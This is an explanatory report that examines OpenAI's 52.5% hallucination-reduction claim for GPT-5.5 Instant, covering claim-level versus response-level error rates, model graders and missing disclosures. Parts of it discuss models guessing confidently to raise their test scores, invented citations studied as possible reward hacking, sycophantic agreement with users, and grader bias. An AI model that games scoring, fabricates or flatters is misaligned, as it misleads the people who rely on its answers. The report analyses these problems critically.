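# GPT-5.5 Instant's reported 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial questions

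## What a hallucination is and how errors in chatbot answers are counted

On 5 May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reported that the model's answers to difficult medical, legal and financial questions contained 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" than those of the previous default, GPT-5.3 Instant.

The default model answers when a user hasn't chosen one. OpenAI calls Instant the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people", so even a small change in its error rate affects a great many answers. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) that the changes to the default model could also increase people's reliance on ChatGPT, and people who rely on it more will probably check its answers less.

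### Instant and Thinking models

ChatGPT runs on language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. They write an answer by making these predictions one after another. An Instant model answers quickly, with little or no reasoning beforehand. A Thinking model takes longer because it works through the problem at length before it answers.

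OpenAI publishes a system card with each major release to report its safety and accuracy tests of the new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the model runs in ChatGPT at a low reasoning effort. The card also states that there is no GPT-5.4 Instant, which is why GPT-5.5 Instant is compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, and that "GPT-5.5 Thinking" is the model OpenAI released as GPT-5.5.

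In mid-2026, ChatGPT could pass a hard question from Instant to Thinking without the user asking, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Paying users could also choose Thinking themselves (for up to ten messages every five hours on the Go plan), while free users had no menu for choosing it. The 52.5% figure compares two Instant models, so it does not cover answers to questions that ChatGPT passed to Thinking. By December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the incoming default for free and Go users.

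### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the company's research, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". They are troublesome because nothing in the wording shows that they are false. In the research paper it summarises, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that sounded like a computer science thesis, and all three were wrong. The researchers also asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

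In OpenAI's tests, a hallucination is a factually false statement that a model presents as true. A second language model with web access checks the answers for factual errors. It counts any claim that contains one, whether the tested model made the claim up or took it from a bad source. Some researchers instead use the word for text that has no basis in the training data or in the user's prompt.

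### From one answer to an error rate

A claim is one checkable factual statement taken from an answer, such as a dose, a date or a court ruling. Suppose that someone who takes warfarin, a drug against blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Here is an invented answer, already split into its claims:

| Claim | Finding |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. | True |
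| Paracetamol is the usual alternative. | True |
| An adult can take up to 6 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours. | False (the usual limit is 4 grams) |
| Too much paracetamol can damage the liver. | True |
| Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. | True |

The claim-level error rate is the share of all claims that contain a factual error, which here is one in five, or 20%. The response-level error rate is the share of answers with at least one factual error, which here is 100% because the only answer contains an error. OpenAI reports both measures in the system card, and the 52.5% figure refers to claims.

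Now take 200 such answers, with five claims each, from an older model and 200 from a newer one. Of the older model's 1,000 claims, 40 are false, a rate of 4%. The newer model gets 19 wrong, a rate of 1.9%. The relative reduction is the fall as a share of the old rate:

(4.0 − 1.9) / 4.0 = 52.5%

The fall is only 2.1 percentage points. A drop from 40% to 19% would also be a relative reduction of 52.5%, so readers can't work out either error rate from that percentage unless they know the other.

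The response-level rate need not fall by the same proportion as the claim-level rate. If each of the older model's 40 false claims is in a different answer, 40 of its 200 answers contain an error. If there are two in each faulty answer, only 20 do. In that second case, if the newer model's 19 false claims are in 19 separate answers, the share of faulty answers falls only from 10% to 9.5%, and a user would hardly notice the improvement. The claim-level rate also depends on the length of an answer. Adding five true, harmless sentences to the warfarin answer would halve its claim-level rate to 10% without removing the dangerous dose. Neither rate gives that dose more weight than a wrong publication year.

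An answer can also do harm without making a false claim. If the dose in the warfarin answer were corrected to 4 grams, its error rate would be zero, but it would still omit that regular use of paracetamol can itself strengthen the effect of warfarin. If the answer had advised waiting a week to see whether the black stools went away, that would be an error of judgement, which a search for factual errors may well miss. Outdated information is a borderline case. "The limit is X" counts as an error once the limit has changed, because it is now false. "The 2015 guideline recommends X" remains true after a newer guideline replaces it, but can mislead a patient just as badly.

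Omissions can cause serious harm in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the AI system, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The percentages do not apply to patients using ChatGPT, because the questions came from doctors and the harm is what could follow if someone applied the advice directly. They do suggest that a hallucination rate, even a very low one, leaves out a large part of what can go wrong.

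### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two causes. One is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that this stage produces errors even when the text contains none.

The proof goes through an easier task: look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as a rough classifier for this, because it gives every statement a probability. Call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. Then try the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random wrong ones, and let m be the share it gets wrong. The model's own error rate, when it writes, is at least

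2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, which is normally very little after pretraining. For each person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the middle term is close to zero. If a birthday never appeared in the text, the classifier does no better than chance, so m is near one half and the bound is close to 100%.

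As a rule of thumb, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear so often. Similarly, a model should be fairly reliable on the standard dose of a common drug, but not on a detail from an obscure court file. The rule does not explain every error. Models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database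 does.

Later stages of training should remove such errors, but they do so only partly. The second cause is that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstention (saying "I don't know" or declining to answer). A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small p is. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstention and one gave partial credit.

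OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error loses three points, and guessing raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models: answer each question twice, and abstain if the answers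 disagree. For GPT-5 it lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when a wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models, with or without a penalty.

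A model can make fewer false claims by getting more facts right or by guessing less, and readers cannot tell from the 52.5% figure alone how much each contributed.

It is still unclear how much of the guessing comes from the scoring. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained to 56.7% in models with further training, and asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the later-stage models. These results fit the incentive account. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to invent was strongest, and it was not. Models that merely follow the instruction to supply sources could produce the same numbers. He concludes "possibly,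 but not proven", which seems right.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of ten small open models. They found internal signals that a question had no answer, but the parts of the network that promote abstention tended to act late and too weakly to reverse a tendency to answer. On average, the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Outsiders cannot repeat this analysis on GPT-5.5 Instant because OpenAI does not release the model's internals.

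In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) supports giving models credit for abstaining but considers it insufficient, because a better public test changes which models look good at release and affects training only where developers also train on that test. He also cites a measurement by Kirichenko and colleagues in which extra training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining. The measurement covers only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a Thinking model is better at saying "I don't know".

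Web search helps with the first cause more than with the second. GPT-5.5 Instant can search, and OpenAI says the release improves its decisions about when to do so. A search may find a fact that appeared once in the training text or that changed last month. But when the search is inconclusive, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues note. Search also doesn't necessarily prevent miscalculation, since a model can find the right interest rate and still get the repayment wrong.

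## August 2025 to March 2026: how OpenAI built its fact-checking test

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results from a grader, a model with web access that checks another model's answers. The main idea came from academic researchers who wanted to measure errors in long answers.

### FActScore and LongFact

A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and other freelancers checked these against Wikipedia. A system's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each. Supported and unsupported facts were mixed in 40% of its sentences, so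 marking whole sentences as right or wrong would have hidden those mixtures.

ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%, although copying the right Wikipedia page would have given it a perfect score. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure, which fits the rule of thumb that models are least reliable on facts that rarely appear in their training data. Facts near the end of a biography were also wrong more often than facts near the start.

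Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It finds relevant passages in Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the score from human checkers. A missed error and a false alarm cancel out in this average, and the researchers warn that the checker is less dependable on any single fact.

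In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the approach from biographies to open-ended questions on many topics with a test called LongFact. According to *HalluLens* (2025), LongFact's checker, SAFE, splits an answer into facts and searches Google instead of relying on one fixed source. The score also depends on how many facts an answer includes, so that a model can't do well just by saying very little.

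Using search to check facts also introduces errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example in which SAFE wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. SAFE ran five searches, but the short extracts Google returned were repetitive and misleading. A newer checker ran one search, examined the top five results in detail and reached the correct answer.

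### The procedure OpenAI published with GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests of factual errors in longer answers. One takes its questions from FActScore and LongFact, and OpenAI published the grading instructions for it in full. The other uses prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and is closer to the test behind the 52.5% figure, but OpenAI disclosed much less about how it works.

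In the test on public questions, the grader is o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. It first reads the question and the answer and lists the factual claims. It is instructed to ignore fiction, leave out claims that are irrelevant to the question, list repeated claims only once and write each claim as a sentence that makes sense on its own. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an attorney. A long answer may produce up to 100 claims.

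An instance of o3 with a web browser then checks each batch of ten claims, given the original question and the whole answer. The grader may run up to three searches per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure, and lists the web pages and passages it relied on. If the tested model had no web access, the grader must overlook statements such as "no reliable information is available online", even when they are false, because the model had no means of checking.

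Two of these rules probably make the measured error rate lower than the true one. FActScore counts a claim against the model if Wikipedia doesn't support it. OpenAI tells its grader to answer "unsure" when the evidence is inconclusive, as it could easily be for an invented detail about an obscure person whom no web page discusses. OpenAI does not say in the card how it counts unsure claims when calculating the error rate.

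The other rule covers mistakes o3 makes when splitting an answer into claims. If the evidence contradicts a claim as o3 listed it, but not the original answer, the grader must not count an error. This is fair to the tested model, but the grader has no matching instruction for when o3 turns a false statement into a true claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how this could happen with a statement about a man named Lanny Flaherty. If the splitting model rewrites the statement as his correct date of birth, the answer gets credit for a fact it did not state.

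Researchers disagree about how common such mistakes are. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misrepresented the answer, though another 13 made no sense without their context. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes splitting answers into claims as a frequent source of noise, especially where claims depend on each other. The 410 claims came from biographies and similar factual texts about science and geography, so the low error rate may not carry over to medical and legal advice. Such advice is full of conditions ("unless you have kidney disease", "if the contract was signed before 2020"), and a claim that loses its condition can change from true to false.

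GPT-5's Thinking model had a much lower error rate than o3 on this test. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, shows that 0.7% and 0.8% of its claims were wrong on the two parts of LongFact and 1.0% on the FActScore biographies, compared with 4.5%, 5.1% and 5.7% for o3. Without browsing, the gap on biographies was wider, at 3.7% against 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. o3 was also the grader, and it found far more errors in its own answers than in the newer model's. This counts against the suspicion that a grader always favours its own answers.

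Without web access, the same Thinking model gave wrong answers to 40% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. OpenAI's researchers chose those questions to be hard, whereas a long biography contains many easy facts, so an error rate means little unless readers know what questions were asked.

### The grader for ChatGPT conversations

For the prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI used a grader with web access that looks for major and minor factual errors. The card does not name the model behind it or include its instructions. OpenAI compared GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, with GPT-4o, and its Thinking model, gpt-5-thinking, with o3. The underlying rates are in the chart OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

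| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The fast model's claim-level error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and 44% fewer of its answers had a major error. The Thinking model's claim-level error rate was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its answers had a major error. The claim-level rate counts minor errors as well as major ones.

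The last column shows that gpt-5-main's answers also had 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's. If every claim was either correct or incorrect, GPT-4o made about 1.0 false claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 0.63, a fall of 38%. That is more than the 26% fall in the claim-level rate because gpt-5-main's answers made fewer claims overall. Shorter answers probably account for some of the improvement in the share of faulty answers, and a user who wanted a full answer might not have welcomed them.

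*Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's public announcement, led with the finding that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. This looks like the card's 44% figure with the word "major" left out. It is not comparable with the 52.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant, which is a reduction in hallucinated claims rather than in answers containing an error.

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge whether extracted claims were factual. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

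The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself. If 10% of claims were false, a useless grader that marked every claim as true would agree with a perfect human checker 90% of the time. A rate of 75% would be more impressive on a sample with many difficult or false claims, but OpenAI does not describe the sample. The human checkers also judged only claims that the grader had picked out, so they could not catch errors in statements it had failed to list.

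OpenAI's confidence in the grader is therefore based mainly on its own inspection of the disagreements. The company did not publish how often each side was right.

### How well do model graders find errors?

A later study of medical answers makes OpenAI's conclusion more believable. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 answers by three chatbots to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers looked for errors in each section of an answer, and then GPT-5 did the same. Where these checks gave different results, medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed the section and decided.

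A single annotator found only 20% to 21% of the sections that the reviewers judged to contain an error. GPT-5 found 71% to 80%, and about 90% of the sections it flagged contained one. The medical experts saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgements on the disputed sections, so the human annotators weren't overlooking only minor errors.

These figures somewhat overstate GPT-5's performance. The reviewers mostly saw sections that an annotator or GPT-5 had flagged, so an error that everyone missed would usually not be counted. They also read GPT-5's comments before making a final decision, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. Cecil and Freedman tested new runs of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini whose findings the reviewers had not seen. These runs found a smaller share of the errors, and a smaller share of their flags were correct, but they still found far more errors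 than a single annotator.

The study also shows that a grader's measured accuracy depends heavily on the people it is compared with. Before the review, the annotators had unanimously marked only six sections as containing an error. Just 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct when measured against the sections on which all annotators agreed, compared with 90% when the same output was measured against the reviewers' decisions. So OpenAI was right to examine the disagreements instead of assuming that the humans were correct, and the 75% may well understate how good its grader was.

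Even the reviewers often disagreed with each other. Two medical experts who looked at the same section reached different conclusions in 19% of cases, and two fact-checkers did so in 33%. These were disputed sections, so reviewers would presumably agree more often on ordinary text. Still, many medical statements have no settled verdict that a grader could get right. One expert may count a missing warning as an error, and another may not.

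Research on other subjects also finds that a model with tools can outperform people at this work. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human and AI judgements on pairs of long factual answers. The AI system that could use external tools matched the reference judgements more often than the human annotators. People get tired and run out of time, and earlier work by Hosking and colleagues, cited in the paper, suggests that confident wording can affect how many errors they notice.

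But the same experiments showed that a model grader is sensitive to its setup. When GPT-4o had no tools, its agreement with the reference judgements was 63% under one set of instructions and 78% under another. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) similarly found that accuracy depends on how the evidence is arranged in the grader's input, as well as whether it is there. Without the ChatGPT test's instructions, outsiders can't repeat it or see how much slightly different instructions would change the result.

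### What grader mistakes do to a percentage reduction

A grader can miss a false claim, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a true claim as false. The two mistakes affect a comparison between models in quite different ways. Let r be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the grader catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly marks as false. Then

measured rate = r·s + (1 − r)·f

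The first term covers the real errors that the grader finds, and the second covers its false alarms. Take a grader that catches 80% of errors (s = 0.8) and wrongly rejects 2% of true claims (f = 0.02). Suppose that the true error rate falls from 4% to 1.9%, a reduction of 52.5%. For the older model, the grader measures

0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.1%

and for the newer one

0.019 × 0.8 + 0.981 × 0.02 = 3.5%

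The measured reduction is only 32%. False alarms add about two percentage points to both rates, so the real improvement looks proportionally smaller. Missed errors have no such effect if the grader misses the same share for both models. With no false alarms (f = 0), the measured rates would be 3.2% and 1.52%, again a 52.5% reduction.

If this grader had measured a 52.5% reduction from 5.1%, the true rate would have fallen by 86%, from 4% to about 0.55%, and OpenAI would have understated the improvement.

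These values of s and f are only an illustration, and 2% may be too high for f. Even a model that made no errors would have a measured rate of f, so a very low measured rate means f must also be low. The o3 procedure measured 0.7% on one part of LongFact, so it can't have wrongly rejected much more than 0.7% of the true claims there. The lowest rate from the ChatGPT grader in August 2025 was 4.5%, so its f could have been higher. False alarms may be more common on difficult medical questions, because experts often disagree about them.

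The measured reduction can also be too large if the grader misses a larger share of the newer model's errors than of the older model's. Suppose there are no false alarms and the true error rate falls from 4% to 3%, a reduction of 25%. If the grader catches 80% of the older model's errors but only 50% of the newer model's, the measured rates are 3.2% and 1.5%. The measured reduction is then 53%, about twice the true one.

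This could happen if the grader and the newer model have learned the same falsehoods. For example, if both were trained on many pages with an outdated dose limit, the model might give the old limit and the grader might accept it after a quick search turns up one of those pages. As a model improves, the errors that are easy to detect disappear first, so a growing share of the remaining errors may be ones the grader would make too.

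Experiments by Min and colleagues offer some evidence for this. When ChatGPT graded its own biographies without looking anything up, it accepted 90.1% of the facts, whereas human checkers found support for only 58.3%, so it must have missed at least three quarters of the errors. The gap was wider for biographies by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, where ChatGPT accepted 82.1% of the facts and human checkers found support for 42.5%. So the problem went beyond a model favouring its own answers, and may partly have been that ChatGPT tended to accept anything plausible.

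Giving ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia brought its estimate for its own biographies down to 65.1%, much closer to the human figure. OpenAI's graders have web access, which should reduce the bias in the same way, and they are far better models than the ChatGPT of 2023. The earlier experiment shows that the bias is possible, but it did not compare two generations of models and gives no reason to think the bias accounts for most of OpenAI's reported reductions.

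Training could create a similar problem. According to the card, OpenAI reduced GPT-5's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users, by using scores for its answers as a reward in training. OpenAI does not say in the section on hallucinations whether it did the same with its factuality grader. If it did, training would have removed the errors that the grader catches and left those it misses, and a test with the same grader would overstate the improvement. Using a grader from another company, or having outside experts check a sample of answers, would help show whether the test has this problem.

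### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI did not publish a comparable test with every release. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gave only SimpleQA results for an updated version of the fast model, which got 52% of the questions wrong, compared with 49% for the August version. The following month, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included no hallucination test.

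In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported a test on ChatGPT prompts, this time for GPT-5.2. OpenAI measured the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with a major one, as before. It also used a language model to select prompts in five areas, including "financial and tax" and "legal and regulatory". With browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each area. If OpenAI used the same grader as in August, false alarms were also below about 1% on those prompts. There was no medical category, and the written results cover only the Thinking model, so they don't show how well the Instant model of the time handled such questions.

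The card describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better, while OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both descriptions are defensible, because the share of answers with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1% with search but only from 12.7% to 12.0% without it, a relative reduction of less than 6%. OpenAI also noted that it had used the maximum reasoning effort and that the models that detected the errors "may make errors themselves".

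On 3 March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) introduced two internal tests that the company would use again in May. One is the high-stakes set, which covers areas such as medicine, law and finance. The other is the user-flagged set, de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users had marked as containing factual errors. The reported reductions in hallucination rates were:

| Test | With web | Without web |
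|---|---|---|
| High-stakes set | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| User-flagged set | 22.5% | 9.6% |

OpenAI compared the new model with unnamed "prior models". GPT-5.2 Instant is the most likely candidate, since the announcement uses it for all of its sample answers. The announcement doesn't include error rates, the number of prompts or a margin of error. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether "hallucination rate" refers to claims or to answers, although it had used the term for claims in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) doesn't provide these details either, because it has no section on hallucinations.

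The larger percentage reductions with web access suggest that GPT-5.3 Instant had become better at using what it found online, an improvement OpenAI also advertised. But a larger percentage reduction doesn't necessarily mean that more errors disappeared. For example, if the older model's error rate were 5% with the web and 10% without it, a 26.8% reduction with the web would remove 1.3 percentage points, while a 19.7% reduction without it would remove 2.0.

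The user-flagged set probably favours a new model because it consists of conversations in which earlier models appeared to go wrong. A new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, would do better on this set than those earlier models. It is therefore a little surprising that GPT-5.3 Instant improved less here than on the high-stakes set. Without web access, it reduced hallucinations on the user-flagged set by less than 10%. These questions may be hard for any model, or some of the users may have been wrong, leaving no error to remove.

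## May 2026: what OpenAI measured and reported for GPT-5.5 Instant

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.5 Instant to all ChatGPT users as the default model, replacing GPT-5.3 Instant after nine weeks. Developers could use the new model under the name "chat-latest". Paying users could switch back to GPT-5.3 Instant for three months.

The headline percentages come from OpenAI's announcement, and the method is in a short section of the system card.

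### The three sets of prompts

OpenAI calls the factuality-heavy set its primary one. It represents ChatGPT conversations that depend on facts, so it presumably leaves out much of what people do with ChatGPT, such as rewriting an email. The other two are the user-flagged set and the high-stakes set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI introduced in March.

OpenAI does not explain where the high-stakes prompts came from. Users may have typed them, or experts or a language model may have written them for the test. OpenAI also doesn't define "difficult". If it picked prompts that GPT-5.3 Instant tended to get wrong, the comparison favours the newer model, which might fail on other prompts that OpenAI left out.

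The user-flagged set gives the new model a similar advantage if some of the conversations are with GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI refers only to "prior models".

In May 2026, OpenAI used a grader with web access for each set and reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with any factual error. Its response-level rate for GPT-5 in August 2025 had counted only responses with a major error, so readers can't compare the two releases on that measure.

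OpenAI warns in the card that the results do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use. It chose prompts that are likely to make a model hallucinate so that the test could detect changes from one model to the next. This is sensible for a research test. If one claim in 200 were false in everyday conversations, OpenAI would have to check 20,000 claims to find 100 errors, whereas 1,000 would be enough on a set where one in ten is false.

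The error rates and the percentage reduction may not carry over to everyday questions. If GPT-5.5 Instant improved mostly on obscure points of tax law, for example, someone asking about a common cold remedy would see little improvement. The improvement could also be larger on easy questions than on hard ones.

### Two percentages out of six

OpenAI compared the models on three sets using two error rates, one for claims and one for answers, which makes six comparisons. In its announcement, it gave percentages for two of these: 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on the high-stakes set and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the user-flagged set. It gave no percentage for its primary set or for the share of answers with an error.

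The announcement describes the gains as largest "in domains where accuracy matters most", which implies that the reduction on the primary set was below 52.5%. OpenAI therefore led with its best result. That is normal in a product announcement, and OpenAI said which prompts the figure came from, but most users would have wanted to know the result for the primary set, which is closest to ordinary factual questions.

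The missing response-level figure may matter more. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had reported both claim-level and response-level figures for GPT-5.5 Thinking on user-flagged conversations. The model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, a difference that someone reading one answer at a time would hardly have noticed. OpenAI explained that the new model made more claims per answer.

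The 23% is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means the new model's share of correct claims was 1.23 times the older model's. The older model's share could then have been at most 81%, since a higher share would have pushed the new model above 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that the error rate fell by 23%.

The announcement does not rule out a similar gap for GPT-5.5 Instant, although a much larger fall in the rate of hallucinated claims should also have produced a larger fall in faulty answers.

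One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how a model can improve and still make errors. A user uploads a worked solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.3 Instant calls the work correct, finds that the user's solution fails when put back into the equation, and wrongly concludes that there is no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant finds the user's algebra error and solves the equation correctly, but it too begins with "Yes - this is correct". A strict grader would find at least one false claim in each answer, so both would count as equally faulty under the response-level rate, even though the claim-level rate could be lower for GPT-5.5 Instant.

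"Fewer hallucinated claims" could also mean the number of false claims or their share of all claims. The two can differ a good deal, as they did for GPT-5's fast model. In May, OpenAI most likely meant the share, because that is what it measured, according to the card.

### The error rates are only in a chart

OpenAI published the two models' error rates, on which these percentages are based, in a chart image but not in the text of the card or the announcement.

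MindStudio, which sells a platform for building AI applications, contrasted a hallucination rate of 20% with one of 3% in a blog post about the new model's accuracy on financial work. Others have repeated this as a fall "from 20% to 3%", but the figures did not come from OpenAI. Such a fall would be a reduction of 85%, not 52.5%. A 52.5% reduction from 20% would leave 9.5%, and a model that reached 3% after a 52.5% reduction would have started at about 6.3%.

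OpenAI published no separate result for the financial part of the high-stakes set, so there is no basis for treating the vendor's figures as results of OpenAI's test. The financial part could in principle have improved by 85% while the medical and legal parts improved less.

### What else OpenAI left out

OpenAI has disclosed different details about its tests with each release. The table covers its tests on ChatGPT conversations and high-stakes prompts, but not the GPT-5 test on public questions.

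| | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | In a chart | Not given | In a chart |
| Claims or answers | Both | Not specified | Both in the card, claims in the announcement |
| Severity of errors | Major errors reported for answers | Not given | Not in the text |
| Web search | On | Results with and without | Not stated |
| Correct claims per answer | Given | Not given | Not in the text |
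| Check of the grader against people | 75% agreement | None reported | None reported |
| Number of prompts | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Confidence intervals | Not given | Not given | Not in the text |

The number of prompts matters because chance has more influence on a small test. Suppose again that an older model makes 40 false claims in 1,000 and a newer one makes 19. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction (roughly, the range of true reductions compatible with the result) would run from about 19% to 72%. With ten times as many claims and the same error rates, it would run from about 44% to 60%. The real intervals would be wider, because one misunderstanding can produce several false claims in the same answer.

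OpenAI gives such details for other tests in the same card. Its gender bias test has over 600 prompts, and one of its biology tests has 350 questions. For disallowed content, such as gore, OpenAI uses McNemar's test to mark which differences between the models are statistically significant. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where one model passed and the other failed, and it would also work for the share of answers with an error.

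In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI reports "significant improvements" but doesn't mention a statistical test, so "significant" may just mean "large". *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, does call one model's improvement on the same three kinds of prompts "statistically significant".

A single figure for three fields can also hide large differences between them. If the older model had made the same number of false claims in each field, reductions of 70% in medicine, 70% in finance and 17.5% in law would average 52.5%. OpenAI reported separate results for legal and financial prompts with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so it has sorted prompts by field before.

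Readers also can't tell whether serious errors fell as much as trivial ones. OpenAI separated major from minor errors in August 2025, and doing so again would have been especially useful for a set of questions it built around high stakes.

In March, OpenAI reported separate results with and without web access, but the single figure in May could come from either setting. ChatGPT users normally have web search, so a test with search would be closer to their experience. But as OpenAI noted when it released GPT-5, many requests from developers' applications do not use browsing. A result with search may not apply to a medical or legal product built without it.

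May's 52.5% reduction can be combined with March's 26.8% reduction with web access only if OpenAI used the same prompts, grader, measure and search setting both times, and if the "prior models" in March were a single model. OpenAI has confirmed none of these conditions. If they all held, the combined reduction would be 65% in about two months.

OpenAI also did not identify the grader or report a new check of its accuracy. The 75% agreement with human checkers dates from August 2025. OpenAI may have replaced the grader since then. A newer grader would probably be better at finding errors, but the 75% figure would not apply to it.

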